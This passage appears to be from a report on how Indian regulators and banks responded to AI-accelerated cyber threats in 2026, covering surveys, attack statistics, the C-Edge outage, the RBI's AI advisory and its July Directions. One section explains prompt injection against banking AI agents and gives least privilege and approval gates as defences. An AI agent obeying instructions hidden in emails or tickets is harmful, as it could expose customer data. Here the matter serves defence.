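Despite that ranking, all but one of the 43 institutions (98%) rated their current cyber risk as very low to moderate. Nearly a third said that the risk had risen over the past year. A bank can believe without contradiction that it is safe today and will be less safe next year. But these banks were answering their supervisor, so they had a reason to sound in control.

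BCG surveyed 42 security chiefs in Indian banking, finance and insurance for its May report. Its bias probably runs the other way, since BCG sells advice on cybersecurity and gains from describing a problem. The two surveys cover different firms and ask different questions, but they overlap on several subjects:

| Subject | RBI survey | BCG survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attacks | Most "developing" or "intermediate" | No more than 50% highly confident in any of seven controls |
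| Old systems | 93% report little or no exposure in critical services | 52% at least mostly confident of handling systems they cannot patch |
| Digital evidence | Needs improvement | 37% highly confident of preserving it |
| Outside vendors | 93% rely on them for at least some security work | 49% have mature controls on vendor risk |
| Boards | Reporting of serious incidents has matured | More than 40% call board oversight of cyber risk informal or reactive |
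| Spending | 81% spend under 5% of revenue on IT | 62% spend under 10% of their IT budget on security |

The two surveys agree most clearly on weaknesses in digital evidence and AI. They have different biases, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that both weaknesses were real.

The RBI's respondents seem to contradict Nagaraju about old systems, but the RBI asked only about systems that no longer get support from their makers, await a major upgrade or cannot receive patches. A 25-year-old payment program that its maker still patches would not count, even if the bank needs two months to test each patch. The question also covered only critical services, and an attacker may enter through a forgotten machine that supports none of them.

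The RBI's 24-hour figure measures a different kind of event from the 263 days that, according to BCG's report, Indian organisations take on average to identify and contain a data breach. The 263-day average comes from an IBM study and covers all industries. A bank notices within minutes when its payment service stops, but a thief may copy customer records without disrupting any service. Handling outages well is therefore weak evidence that a bank can detect quiet intruders. Only 39% of BCG's respondents were highly confident that they could detect and investigate an AI-driven attack fast enough.

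The spending figures suggest that security budgets are small. A firm that spends 5% of its revenue on IT and 10% of that on security spends 0.5% of its revenue on security, and many Indian firms may spend less. In BCG's global comparison, 76% of financial firms put more than 10% of their IT budget into security. The RBI cautions that IT spending depends on how a firm is organised, for example on whether a parent company pays for shared systems. It also found that 71% of respondents had raised security's share of their IT budgets over three years, and about 67% had added IT and security staff in the year to March 2026.

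Neither survey measured how many days a bank takes to install an urgent patch. The RBI may have better information than it has published. In the year to March 2026, it studied how the firms it supervises manage vulnerabilities and whether they have enough security staff, according to *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026), a chapter of the RBI's annual report. The chapter does not include the findings.

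### What the attack counts measure

News reports often illustrate the danger to Indian banks with very large numbers of attacks. Most of these numbers count attempts, so they don't measure how often attacks succeeded.

The RBI's website received more than 61 million attempted attacks in the last three months of 2025, up from 19 million between April and June, according to Outlook Money's *Cyberattack attempts on RBI website rise to 61 million in Q3*. The RBI said it had blocked all of them. The security company Indusface, whose figures Mint reports, counted about 4.1 million attacks a month on India's whole financial industry in 2025, or roughly 12.3 million in three months. The RBI and Indusface were evidently counting different things, since otherwise a single website would have received five times as many attacks as the entire industry.

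Another widely reported number, 2.9 million incidents in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2021, covers every sector of the Indian economy. BCG took it from CERT-In's records. DSCI's press release, *Cyber threats escalate across Indian financial institutions as AI reshapes the cybersecurity landscape*, put the number in a sentence about financial firms. IANS's news report *Indian BFSI sector faces cyberattacks at 1.6 times global average* (2026) then described all 2.9 million as incidents in banking, finance and insurance.

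A lower figure, 493,000 attacks in a year, is exactly 17% of 2.9 million. BCG's report gives 17% as the financial sector's share of attacks in India, so somebody probably multiplied the two numbers. The result is unreliable because BCG took the 17% from security companies' research, not from CERT-In. The attacks in a company's sample may have a quite different mix of victims from the incidents that organisations report to a government agency.

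CERT-In has its own figures for banks, and they are far lower. A junior minister gave them to parliament in December 2024, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Impact of Digital Banking Business on Cyber Security* (2024):

| Year | Scanning and probing | Viruses and other malware | Phishing | Website hacking | All incidents in banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 86,585 | 9,203 | 215 | 18 | 122,764 |
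| 2022 | 10,220 | 2,559 | 1,145 | 57 | 27,482 |
| 2023 | 12,330 | 1,185 | 401 | 39 | 23,158 |

The totals include types of incident that the table does not list. In 2023 CERT-In handled about 1.6 million incidents across India, so banking accounted for 1.4% of them. A 17% share would have been 272,000, nearly 12 times the number the ministry reported. Including insurers and other financial firms would raise the share somewhat, but probably not to 17%.

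The table also shows that a fall in incidents does not necessarily mean defences have improved. Incidents at banks fell by more than three-quarters between 2021 and 2022, but four-fifths of the drop came from scanning and probing, in which someone checks a bank's systems for openings without necessarily getting in. Website hacking, which is rare but more serious, tripled over the same period.

Successful breaches would be a better measure. Mint, citing RBI data, reports 248 cyber incidents at commercial banks in 2025. However, the aggregator Multibagg AI, citing a government reply in parliament, gives the same number for successful data breaches between June 2018 and March 2022. Of those, 205 were at private banks, 41 at state-owned banks and two at foreign banks. Mint most likely repeated the old number as a new one. The older figure works out to about 65 known breaches a year, all before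 the current generation of AI models.

### Shared suppliers and the C-Edge outage

Indian banks buy much of their technology and security from other companies. In the RBI's survey, 93% of institutions depended partly or substantially on vendors for security work such as monitoring networks and responding to incidents. Three-quarters had a moderate to very high dependence on outside providers for critical applications. The institutions ranked this dependence as their second-greatest cyber risk, after AI.

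Outsourcing makes sense for an individual bank, especially a small one that cannot afford round-the-clock specialists, but many banks choose the same suppliers. BCG writes that a handful of companies provide the software behind customer accounts, identity checks and connections to the Unified Payments Interface, India's instant payment system. A failure at one of these companies can therefore affect many banks at once, the kind of correlated failure that worried the IMF.

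This happened in July 2024, when criminals attacked the supplier C-Edge Technologies with ransomware. The attack disrupted payment systems at nearly 300 smaller banks and temporarily took them offline, Mint reported. BCG, which does not name the supplier, adds that the victims were co-operative banks and regional rural banks, which serve mainly rural customers. The attackers got in through an unpatched server that the supplier used to automate software work.

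Patching their own machines would not have protected these banks. BCG recommends that a bank identify the suppliers it cannot operate without, write patching deadlines into their contracts and rehearse a failure with them.

One neglected server was enough for the C-Edge attack to cut off hundreds of banks, almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos. The reports do not attribute the attack to AI.

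Large banks share suppliers too. Mint describes a September 2025 case in which a cloud storage server exposed the banking data of nearly 300,000 people, including details of loans from several large banks and finance companies. But BCG considers the middle of the market most exposed, including mid-sized private banks, small finance banks and urban co-operative banks. These banks moved their services online quickly and connected to the same infrastructure as the large banks, with a fraction of their security budgets.

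The RBI also knew less about some of these banks. Its annual report of 29 May describes an exercise to map the links between commercial banks and their technology suppliers, using questionnaires that covered all major banks. The RBI planned the same exercise for urban co-operative banks in the year to March 2027. It had drafted updated cybersecurity guidelines for them but had not yet published them for comment. Its supervision department does not cover regional rural banks, the other group that the C-Edge attack hit.

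### Was the RBI "fully prepared"?

On 5 June, between Nagaraju's speech and the survey, RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J answered questions about Mythos. The Free Press Journal paraphrased him as saying the RBI was fully prepared for both conventional and AI-related cyber threats, though the words it quoted directly were "mindfully prepared". He referred to the advisories the RBI had sent to the firms it regulates, and said the government and financial regulators were following the model closely.

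He was talking about the RBI and the survey was about banks, so the survey does not contradict him. A supervisor can have its staff, plans and contacts ready while the banks it supervises are still developing their defences. Among its preparations, the RBI had opened a "cyber range", where banks practise responding to simulated attacks, including some modelled on actual incidents. It had also carried out most of the recommendations of a working group that wanted the same basic security rules across the financial sector.

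It is harder to reconcile "fully prepared" with the list of unfinished work in the RBI's annual report, which had come out a week earlier:

- The RBI was still completing its basic requirements for preserving digital evidence, one of the two weaknesses that the survey later identified.
- It planned to review the cyber risks from banks' own use of AI tools during the year to March 2027.
- It was still discussing how to run crisis simulations across the whole market, which would test what happens when many institutions fail together.

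A national cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector was also unfinished. It is meant to set responsibilities and deadlines for every financial regulator, and an inter-ministerial group had been working on it since August 2025. The Reserve Bank of India's *Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026), published on 30 June as another chapter of the report that contained the survey, said the draft was at an advanced stage. It also said the new AI models highlighted "the urgency of establishing comprehensive frameworks" for cyber resilience, AI governance and the risks from suppliers.

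## The Reserve Bank of India's April advisory and its June deadline

The RBI's first measure against AI-driven attacks was AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards, an advisory it issued to commercial banks on 27 April 2026, 20 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. In June the press reported that the RBI also wanted a gap assessment and a dated action plan from each bank by the end of the month. The gap assessment compares a bank's existing controls with those in the advisory, and the action plan sets out how the bank will close the gaps. The ECB asked its banks for action plans a week after that deadline.

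### From consultations to an advisory

By 22 April the RBI had made a preliminary assessment and was concerned that Mythos could help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than banks could patch them, according to Tech Observer's *RBI consults global regulators over Anthropic Claude Mythos risks*, which summarises a Reuters report. The RBI made this assessment without access to the model, which Anthropic had given to only a few American organisations. It therefore held discussions with the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, which were closer to the company, and was considering approaching Anthropic directly.

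None of the three central banks has published what they told each other. The Federal Reserve was probably the more useful contact, because several large American banks were testing the model and the Fed's chair had already discussed it with bank chief executives.

On 23 April a senior finance ministry official said that the ministry and the RBI were still studying how far Indian finance was at risk, according to Rediff's *Banks On Alert Over AI Security Risks* (2026). The RBI issued its advisory four days later, evidently without waiting for a full answer. Most of the advisory did not depend on one, because software inventories, drills and zero trust were established practice long before Mythos and would help banks even if the model turned out to be weaker than Anthropic reported.

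CERT-In had issued its own "high-severity" advisory on 26 April. According to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), it warned that the newest AI models could find vulnerabilities, write exploits and run multi-stage attacks with little human help. The RBI's advisory came from the part of its supervision department that examines cybersecurity and IT risk. On 1 June, the RBI issued a second advisory with the same name for non-bank payment system operators.

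### What the May reports referred to

Outlook Business wrote on 11 May that the RBI "mandates stronger cyber frameworks". It could have meant the advisory, issued two weeks earlier, or the Reserve Bank of India's *Commercial Banks* (2026), a draft of binding cybersecurity rules that was online by 22 April.

The advisory is the more likely source, because the article was about AI-driven attacks and the draft covers banks' management of technology in general. The journalist's wording fits the draft slightly better, since the draft's full title contains the word "framework" and rules can mandate something, whereas an advisory normally advises. But a draft mandates nothing until the RBI issues it in final form. The journalist may also have had both documents in mind, or may have been loosely describing the RBI's policy as a whole, since it also had an older Cyber Security Framework for banks.

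### Clause 4: defending the bank's systems

The RBI appears to have sent the advisory directly to the institutions it covers, and no public copy has been found. The only available source for the individual clauses is a summary in KPMG's June guide, *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026). The guide condenses each clause to a few lines, so it may omit exceptions or numerical limits in the original.

In clause 4.1, the Reserve Bank asks banks to assess periodically how AI-driven attacks could affect their critical systems, and to strengthen their preparations accordingly. If a bank's older assessments assume that attackers need weeks to exploit a new flaw, the bank would now have to repeat them assuming that attackers need only hours.

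Under clause 4.2, which covers network design, banks should "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder were already inside, and adopt zero trust. Suppose an attacker steals a branch clerk's password. In a network that trusts insiders, the clerk's computer may be able to reach hundreds of servers. Under zero trust, it can reach only the few applications the clerk uses, and any attempt to open the payment database is checked again or refused. Banks should also set up their systems securely from the start and test the security of any important change.

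Clause 4.3 calls for faster patching of critical and exposed systems, although KPMG doesn't mention a number of days. Much of the clause is about knowing what to patch. Banks should keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems and a software bill of materials, which lists the components in each program. The same open-source component can be in dozens of products that a bank has bought from different vendors. When somebody publishes a flaw in that component, a bank with complete lists can find the affected products in minutes instead of asking each vendor and waiting for answers. But the vendors have to supply the lists, so a bank can't meet this part of the clause alone.

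Under clause 4.4, banks should watch for signs of AI-driven attacks, adjust their detection tools as they learn about new threats, and run drills and simulated break-ins. They should also revise their incident plans for faster attacks. A plan that gives a manager two hours to decide whether to disconnect a server is too slow for an intruder who moves to other machines in 29 minutes, the average that CrowdStrike measured. The bank could instead let the night shift disconnect the server and then call the manager.

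Clause 4.5 covers impersonation. AI can write a convincing email or clone an executive's voice, so banks should review their controls and test employees with realistic exercises. A cloned voice can defeat a control that depends on recognising the caller, but it is less likely to work if staff must hang up and call back on a number from the bank's own directory. Threatcop, an Indian company that sells such exercises, argues that banks' evidence of compliance must cover people as well as technology. It has a commercial interest in that reading, but KPMG's summary of the clause supports it.

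Under clause 4.6, staff may use AI tools for security and IT work only through approved arrangements. An engineer who pastes source code or a network diagram into a public chatbot may reveal the information an attacker most wants. However, Kawale and Panda (2026) reported in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*, citing unnamed sources, that the RBI also wanted banks to test their defences with AI. The newsletter All About Fintech (2026) points out that a bank that has kept AI out of its systems entirely cannot do that. A model run on the bank's own servers would avoid most of this conflict, but it would probably be weaker than the best models.

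### Clause 5: governing the bank's own AI

Clause 5 has 13 parts and deals with the AI that banks themselves use. In the spring of 2026 this was mostly chatbots, customer support, compliance work and automated replies, according to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns* (2026). Much of the clause therefore prepares banks for uses that they had hardly begun. KPMG's summary of 11 of the parts comes down to this:

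| Subject | Clauses | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 5.1, 5.2 | A framework for governing AI. A risk rating and an owner for each AI system, from approval to retirement |
| Building and changing AI systems | 5.3, 5.7 | An inventory of important AI systems. Review, testing and a way to undo each major change |
| Data | 5.4 | Limits on access, encryption and protection against leaks |
| Attacks on AI | 5.5 | Safeguards against hidden instructions, corrupted training data and tampering with the model |
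| Results | 5.6 | Continuous monitoring, with checks of the output against what the bank expects |
| Records and recovery | 5.8, 5.9 | Logs of inputs, outputs and decisions. Fallback arrangements and a way for people to override the system |
| Staff and audit | 5.12, 5.13 | Rules for employees' use of AI. Audits, security tests and training, including for the board |

The other two parts, on AI agents and on outside suppliers, raise harder problems.

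An AI agent is a program that can produce text and also take actions, such as changing a setting or restarting a server. To take those actions it needs an account, as an employee does. In clause 5.10, the Reserve Bank tells banks to define any AI tool with access to their systems as a privileged non-human identity, which puts the tool under the kind of controls they apply to system administrators.

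Ordinary programs have accounts too, but they do the same few things every time. An agent chooses its actions based partly on what it reads, so an attacker may be able to make it follow instructions hidden in an email, web page or support ticket. This attack is called prompt injection, and the harm it does depends on what the agent has permission to do.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to sort reports of vulnerabilities and install patches. Under the principle of least privilege, the bank gives it only the permissions the job needs, so it can patch servers but not open customer records. The bank may restrict it further to certain servers. With an approval gate, a person has to agree before the agent changes a live system. The bank logs everything the agent does and regularly checks whether the agent still needs each permission. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to copy the customer database,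 the attempt fails and is logged.

Approval gates take up people's time, though. If the agent proposes 200 changes a day and an engineer spends five minutes on each, the reviews take almost 17 hours, which is full-time work for about two engineers. Under that pressure, reviewers may start to approve changes without reading them. A bank could avoid this by letting the agent work alone on test machines and approving changes to live systems in batches.

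The Indian Banks' Association puts more emphasis on speed. Its August paper recommends that AI contain attacks and repair systems "without human delay", but also that banks treat agents as untrusted and give them as few permissions as possible. A bank can follow both recommendations only if it decides beforehand which actions an agent may take alone. An agent could reasonably disconnect a laptop without approval, because that is easy to reverse, but not shut down a payment server.

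Under clause 5.11, banks should put AI services and other products that contain AI through their usual supplier risk assessment. If they find a weakness they can't remove, they should add their own controls to compensate. KPMG's main concerns are that a supplier could misuse sensitive data and that the bank may have only limited rights to audit the supplier or leave the contract.

A bank first has to find out who its AI suppliers are. All About Fintech notes that vendors sometimes quietly add AI to products banks already use. For example, the maker of a customer service program might start sending chats to an AI company to be summarized. The bank would then depend on both companies but have a contract with only one.

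Clause 5.7 extends the bank's change-control procedures to outside AI services, which is hard to put into practice. An AI company can replace the model behind a service overnight, and the bank's earlier tests then no longer apply. The bank can ask for advance notice, or rerun a set of test questions after every change. But a mid-sized bank has little bargaining power with a large AI company, so it may have to rely on measures it controls, such as removing names and account numbers before any data leaves the bank.

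Since 2018, Indian law has also required payment companies to store all transaction data only on servers in India, which makes it difficult to use a model that runs abroad. If many banks choose the same model, a trick that manipulates it at one bank may work at all of them. The Indian Banks' Association lists this kind of concentration as a risk, but a bank that assesses its own suppliers will not see how many other banks use them.

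### One bank's gap assessment and action plan

Kawale and Panda report that the RBI asked banks to complete a board-approved gap assessment and draw up a time-bound action plan by the end of June. The Hindi edition of their newspaper, Business Standard, carried the news on 9 June in अंशु's *RBI AI cybersecurity guidelines* (2026). KPMG does not mention the deadline in its guide, and in its web summary, *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards (AI-ACT&RS)*, it only urges firms to treat the advisory as "a resilience gap assessment moment". The RBI may therefore have set the date in a separate message.

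Commercial banks had 64 days between the advisory and the deadline. If the deadline also applied to payment operators, they had 29.

Under clause 4.3, a bank is to record, approve and track every vulnerability it leaves unfixed. In a hypothetical example of the exercise, a mid-sized bank has 120 servers behind its critical services. Its security staff compare the patch records with the list of approved exceptions and find that 30 servers have overdue patches, but only 12 of those are on the list. The other 18 are the gap, because nobody with authority has accepted the risk of leaving them unpatched.

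The staff then examine the 18 servers with an approved AI tool. Outsiders can reach four of them from the internet. Another eight are internal servers whose patches the staff have postponed for lack of time. The last six run an old lending program that its maker no longer supports, so no patch will come.

These findings go to the board. All About Fintech argues that a board has not done its job if it sees only a plan for future tests, and that a named person, instead of a department, should be responsible for each measure. In *The new cybersecurity imperative*, Swaminathan (2026) suggested questions for bank boards, such as which services are most critical and how quickly the bank could restore them. He is the RBI deputy governor who answered questions about Mythos in June, but he wrote the article in a personal capacity. At this bank, a director might ask whether branches could still make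 loans if the bank disconnected the six old servers.

The board approves the assessment and a plan along these lines:

| Gap | Measure | Person responsible | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four servers open to the internet | Block outside access at once, then patch | Named network manager | 10 July 2026 | A new scan from outside |
| Eight servers with postponed patches | Test and install the patches | Named payments manager | 31 August 2026 | Patch records |
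| Six servers with no support | Isolate them, then replace the program | Named chief information officer | Isolated by 31 July 2026, replaced by 31 March 2027 | A simulated break-in, and a quarterly review of the exception |

The bank needs to complete the assessment and have the plan approved by 30 June, but it doesn't need to finish the repairs by then. An inspector who comes six months later can check whether the first two measures are complete and whether the six old servers are cut off from the rest of the network.

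It is less clear whether banks had to send the plan to the RBI. Outlook Business, summarising the Business Standard report, wrote that they had to "submit" it, and All About Fintech and Threatcop agree. The Business Standard report itself does not say this, so some banks may have kept their plans ready for inspection instead.

### Who had to comply, and was the advisory binding?

According to KPMG, the first advisory went to all commercial banks, including foreign banks in India, small finance banks and payments banks, and the second went to non-bank payment operators. Kawale and Panda referred more broadly to banks and other regulated entities. Threatcop says the advisory covered every firm the RBI regulates, including co-operative banks, finance companies and credit information companies.

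KPMG's account is the most reliable because it dates each advisory and lists the recipients. Threatcop dates everything to June and may have confused the April advisory with its extension. The RBI may also have sent similar messages to firms KPMG doesn't list. Swaminathan told reporters in June that "we have issued the required advisories", without naming the recipients. If KPMG's list is complete, the RBI left out the co-operative banks, which were among the main victims of the C-Edge attack.

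Accounts also differ on whether the advisory was compulsory. Kartik Shinde, a partner at the consultancy EY, told Business Standard that regulated firms "are required" to do the gap assessment. The Indian Banks' Association listed the assessment under "key suggestions". EY sells compliance services and the association represents the banks, so each has a reason to describe the assessment as it did.

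An advisory normally lacks the legal force of the Directions that the Reserve Bank of India issues under the Banking Regulation Act, though only the full text could show whether this one cited any legal powers. When the finance ministry answered a parliamentary question on 27 July about rules and guidelines for AI in finance, it listed an RBI report on responsible AI and CERT-In's advisory, but not the RBI's advisory, according to TaxGuru's *Government Issues AI Governance Framework for Financial Sector* (2026). The omission is more consistent with a supervisor's message to the firms it oversees than with a public regulation.

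A bank would still have been unwise to ignore the advisory, because the RBI inspects banks, can ask what they have done, and can use Section 35-A of the Act to turn advice into a binding direction. In practice, the advisory probably worked much like the ECB's July letter, which was also not a formal decision but was hard to refuse.

### What banks and payment companies found difficult

One payments executive told Kawale and Panda that the main problem was speed. Companies had always found and fixed flaws in a cycle, the executive said, but they now had to install patches extremely fast, and all of them were trying to improve. This is harder for small banks, which can't patch much of their older systems at a modern pace, according to All About Fintech.

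Firms were also unsure how to test with AI safely. Some fintech companies were still waiting for access to Mythos and were looking at public models. They worried that using these might break the rules on storing data in India or reveal how their internal systems worked.

Several regulators were making demands at the same time. India's insurance regulator gave insurers until 22 May to report what they were doing about AI-driven threats, according to The Mainstream. A fintech company licensed as a payments aggregator (which collects payments for merchants) or an insurance aggregator (which compares policies) answers to three to five authorities on cybersecurity, according to All About Fintech. Their requirements overlap but differ, so one gap assessment may not satisfy them all.

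Banks were also short of security staff. A senior banker at a large private bank said that India did not have enough experienced security chiefs for its hundreds of banks and finance companies, according to Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026). The banker added that the candidates must also be willing to work for smaller firms. The State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, was offering up to 16 million rupees a year for a chief AI officer, which few small banks could match. The shortage extends beyond India. In a survey by the security company Fortinet, 66% of Asia-Pacific respondents had trouble finding security staff with AI experience.

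Firms without in-house specialists have to buy expertise, and consultancies offered it. EY had developed a method for responding to the advisory, KPMG offered to match the advisory's clauses to its own AI framework, and Protiviti produced the August paper with the Indian Banks' Association. Most public information about the advisory therefore comes from companies that earn money by helping firms comply with it.

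An experienced consultant can save a bank months of work and knows what other banks have missed, but the bank may end up with a plan that exists only on paper. All About Fintech reports many cases in which a working group writes a policy that describes the threat accurately, the board approves it, and nobody learns whether the bank can defend itself. Swaminathan wrote in June that the effectiveness of the RBI's expectations did not lie "in formal compliance alone". If many banks use the same consultancy's template, they may also overlook the same weaknesses.

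### After 30 June

No public figures show how many institutions met the deadline, how good their plans were, or how many of the gaps they have closed. In *Indian Banks Adopt Four-Pillar AI Defense to Shield Against Cyber Threats*, on the investor site Whalesbook, Shah reports that banks submitted plans with four parts: control over software code and identities, detection with AI, networks divided into small sections, and zero trust. The story does not name a bank or a source, so it is weak evidence. It also reports that banks wanted to depend less on outside vendors for critical code, which would be slow and expensive because Indian banks rely heavily on vendors.

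RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra met the heads of state-owned banks and some private ones on 14 July. He stressed the need for robust cybersecurity but also encouraged them to use AI to reach more customers and cut costs, according to Prokerala's *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (2026). Clause 5 would cover new AI systems of that kind.

Better evidence comes from the autumn, when the RBI held a series of meetings in which it asked banks for proof that they were complying with existing rules and for details of how they were preparing for AI-related risks. Three unnamed people described the meetings to Reuters, whose 30 October report was published by VCCircle as *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026). One of them, a consultant to large banks, said the RBI was pressing banks because implementation was lagging. This is one person's judgement, but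 the RBI would have had less need to ask for proof if the June plans had satisfied it.

The meetings followed several attacks. On 8 and 9 October, thieves took about $2 million from two finance companies in Mumbai through more than 700 instant transfers. The companies held their money at ICICI Bank and sent payment instructions to the bank through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software communicate. The attackers compromised the API, according to a police complaint that Reuters saw. CERT-In warned on 9 October that hackers were stealing API credentials, possibly with the help of AI. Separately, data on 3,900 customers leaked from the State Bank of India.

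If the thieves used stolen credentials, faster patching alone would not have stopped them. The advisory's measures on zero trust and monitoring are more relevant. Zero trust would have the bank check even instructions from a known partner, and monitoring might have caught hundreds of unusual transfers sooner. But the victims were finance companies, which are not on KPMG's list of the advisory's recipients. One of Reuters' sources said hackers see smaller lenders, finance companies and their suppliers as "softer targets". Business Standard reported in November that the RBI had since asked both banks and finance companies to tighten their controls on APIs, outside systems and transfers.

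By then the RBI was also using routine audits to ask whether firms had a chief information security officer. An executive at a payment company said the RBI wanted a point of contact for its concerns and was asking whether firms could use AI to defend themselves. These are basic questions to be asking seven months after an advisory that dealt with zero trust and AI agents, and they suggest that some payment companies had nobody in charge of carrying out a plan.

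## The Reserve Bank of India's binding cybersecurity rules of July 2026

On 31 July 2026, three months after its advisory, the RBI issued binding cybersecurity rules for banks, the Cybersecurity, Technology: Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework Directions, which took effect the same day. The RBI would have issued them even without Mythos. It had published the drafts on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced the model, as part of a project to consolidate its existing rules. Neither the draft nor the final text for commercial banks mentions AI.

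### A consolidation that began before Mythos

By November 2025 the RBI's regulation department had merged more than 9,000 circulars into 238 sets of rules. The supervision department, which examines banks' cybersecurity, then did the same with its own circulars. The RBI's *Consolidation of Supervisory Instructions* (2026), the press release that accompanied the April drafts, announced that 64 Directions would replace 626 circulars. The Directions covered 11 types of institution, from commercial banks to credit information companies.

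The drafts brought together instructions that existed up to 8 April. The RBI asked for comments by 8 May on whether the drafts were complete and accurate, and ruled out suggestions for changing their substance. So a bank that wanted the rules to deal with Mythos could not have used the consultation to get that change. The RBI's staff are also very unlikely to have drafted the 64 documents in the day after Anthropic's announcement.

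For commercial banks, the Directions replaced the Cyber Security Framework of June 2016 and later rules on IT governance. Legal Wires traces the 2016 framework to a committee led by Gopalakrishna, an RBI executive director. The committee had recommended that banks set up dedicated security teams, check continuously for vulnerabilities and report incidents to a central authority. The RBI's *Master Direction on Information Technology Governance, Risk, Controls and Assurance Practices* (2023) set out the governance rules in a single document for most banks, finance companies and credit information companies.

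Indian banks were therefore already under binding cybersecurity rules in May 2026, when the press reported an RBI mandate. The July Directions mainly changed where banks find those rules. KPMG (2026) describes this as a move from fragmented instructions to a unified set for each type of institution. On the same day, the RBI issued separate Directions on digital payment security, which also took effect immediately.

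### Legal force and penalties

The Reserve Bank of India relied mainly on Section 35-A of the Banking Regulation Act to issue the rules. That section lets it give banks directions in the public interest. Most of the 233 paragraphs for commercial banks use the word "shall", which makes them compulsory. A few use "may", which makes them optional. For example, a bank can choose whether to hire specialists to imitate real attackers.

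The cybersecurity Directions contain no scale of fines. Penalties come from the Act, as they do for separate Directions issued that day on the returns banks must file (summarised in TaxGuru, 2026). The cybersecurity Directions also preserve penalties under the old rules, so a bank that broke the 2016 framework in June 2026 can still be penalised, even though the RBI repealed the framework in July.

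Foreign banks that operate in India through branches have more freedom, because for much of the text they can depart from a rule if the RBI accepts their reasons. This "comply or explain" option covers the frequency of security tests and recovery drills, but not the deadline for reporting incidents or the duty to have an emergency process for patches.

### What commercial banks have to do, and how often

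The text gives fixed intervals for meetings, reports and tests, but not for patches:

| Duty | Deadline or frequency | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Report a cyber incident to the RBI | Within six hours of detection | 182 |
| Install security patches | "Expeditiously", under the bank's own policy | 58 |
| Examine critical systems for vulnerabilities | At least every six months | 151 |
| Try to break into those systems (penetration test) | At least every 12 months | 151 |
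| Practise recovery of critical systems at the backup site | At least every half-year | 165 |
| Report to committees on repairs after security tests | At least quarterly | 161 |
| Review the bank's cyber preparedness before the board or one of its committees | At least quarterly | 28 |
| Review security and technology policies at board level | At least yearly | 8 |

The board must approve the bank's technology and security policies. It must also set up an IT strategy committee of at least three directors that meets every quarter. An independent director with at least seven years' relevant experience must chair the committee, which checks, among other things, that the security budget matches the threats the bank faces. Board members and senior managers must also have yearly training on cyber risks.

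The chief information security officer (CISO) must report to the executive in charge of risk, and cannot report directly to the head of IT or have business targets. This reporting line matters for patching because the head of IT is usually responsible for keeping systems running, and each patch might interrupt them. A CISO who worked for the head of IT might hesitate to tell the board that 18 servers have gone unpatched for months.

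Banks must assess the risk to each information asset, including data, hardware and software, and rate risks on a scale such as low to very high. They must review their security policies every year in light of new threats. If a bank chooses a cheaper but riskier design for its systems, it must write down its reasons so that supervisors can examine them.

The basic controls include an up-to-date inventory, limits on who can install software, and a second proof of identity for anyone with privileged access to critical systems. A security operations centre must monitor the bank's network around the clock. These controls would also help against an attacker using AI, especially one who got in with a stolen password.

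### Patching and testing

The Reserve Bank wants an emergency process for patching critical vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting or that have attracted wide attention. Those criteria were a reasonable way to identify urgent patches before Mythos, but a bank that waits for reports of an attack may now patch too late. In Anthropic's June tests, Mythos built its first exploit from a Firefox patch in just under an hour.

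Another paragraph gives better guidance by requiring banks to patch in a way that minimises both the number of vulnerable systems and the time they stay exposed. Suppose a bank has 50 servers with the same flaw. If it patches them all after four days, the total exposure is 200 server-days (50 × 4). If it patches 45 after one day and the other five after 11 days, the total is half that, 100 server-days (45 × 1 + 5 × 11), even though the slowest patches take almost three times as long.

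Like DORA, the Directions require caution as well as speed. A bank must assess how a patch could affect its business, obtain the necessary approvals and have a way to recover if the patch fails. It must also keep the patches at its main and backup sites identical. The RBI suggests patch latency, the delay before a bank installs a patch, as one measure banks could track. If the RBI collected this figure from every bank, it would have the comparison that its June survey lacked.

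The testing intervals look long given the speed of AI-driven attacks. If a serious flaw becomes public the day after a bank's assessment, the next compulsory one may be six months away. If flaws appear evenly through the year, the average wait is three months. EU rules require at least weekly scans of the systems behind critical functions.

The comparison is a little unfair to India, because a vulnerability assessment can be much more thorough than an automated scan. Indian banks must also track new patches continuously and test again after a new system or major upgrade goes live. But a bank that did only the compulsory assessments could miss a misconfigured server for months.

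Banks also have to get written confirmation from software vendors that an application has no known vulnerabilities. This may catch careless vendors, but it can't cover a zero-day, and it becomes less useful each time somebody finds a new flaw. Banks must also obtain the source code of critical applications, or arrange for a third party to hold it in case the vendor fails. This requirement is more useful against AI-assisted attackers, because a bank that has the code may be able to have its own staff find and repair flaws.

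### Reporting and recovery

The six-hour reporting period starts when the bank detects an incident. If intruders enter on Monday and the bank notices them at 2 a.m. on Friday, its report is due by 8 a.m. that day. The deadline therefore helps the RBI warn other banks, but it does not help a bank detect intruders sooner.

The definition of an incident covers faults as well as attacks. A patch that takes a payment system offline could count, because the definition of cybersecurity includes keeping systems available. A bank that patches often might therefore have to report several incidents a month without being attacked. DORA, by contrast, requires reports only of major incidents. The RBI may get earlier warnings as a result, but its staff also have more minor reports to sort through.

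Under the recovery rules, a bank must move its critical systems to the backup site at least every six months and run its normal business there for a full working day. Some problems appear only under real use. For example, a backup server may be able to start the payment system but not handle the afternoon's volume of transfers.

The bank should also aim to lose almost no data from critical systems. The moment to which it must be able to restore its data is called the recovery point objective. If a bank handles 10,000 transactions a minute and its last usable copy is five minutes old, it has to reconstruct up to 50,000 transactions. Copying data continuously avoids this, but may also copy an attacker's changes. Banks therefore need older backups that the attacker can't reach. The Directions require banks to protect their backups and test whether they can restore them.

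### Suppliers

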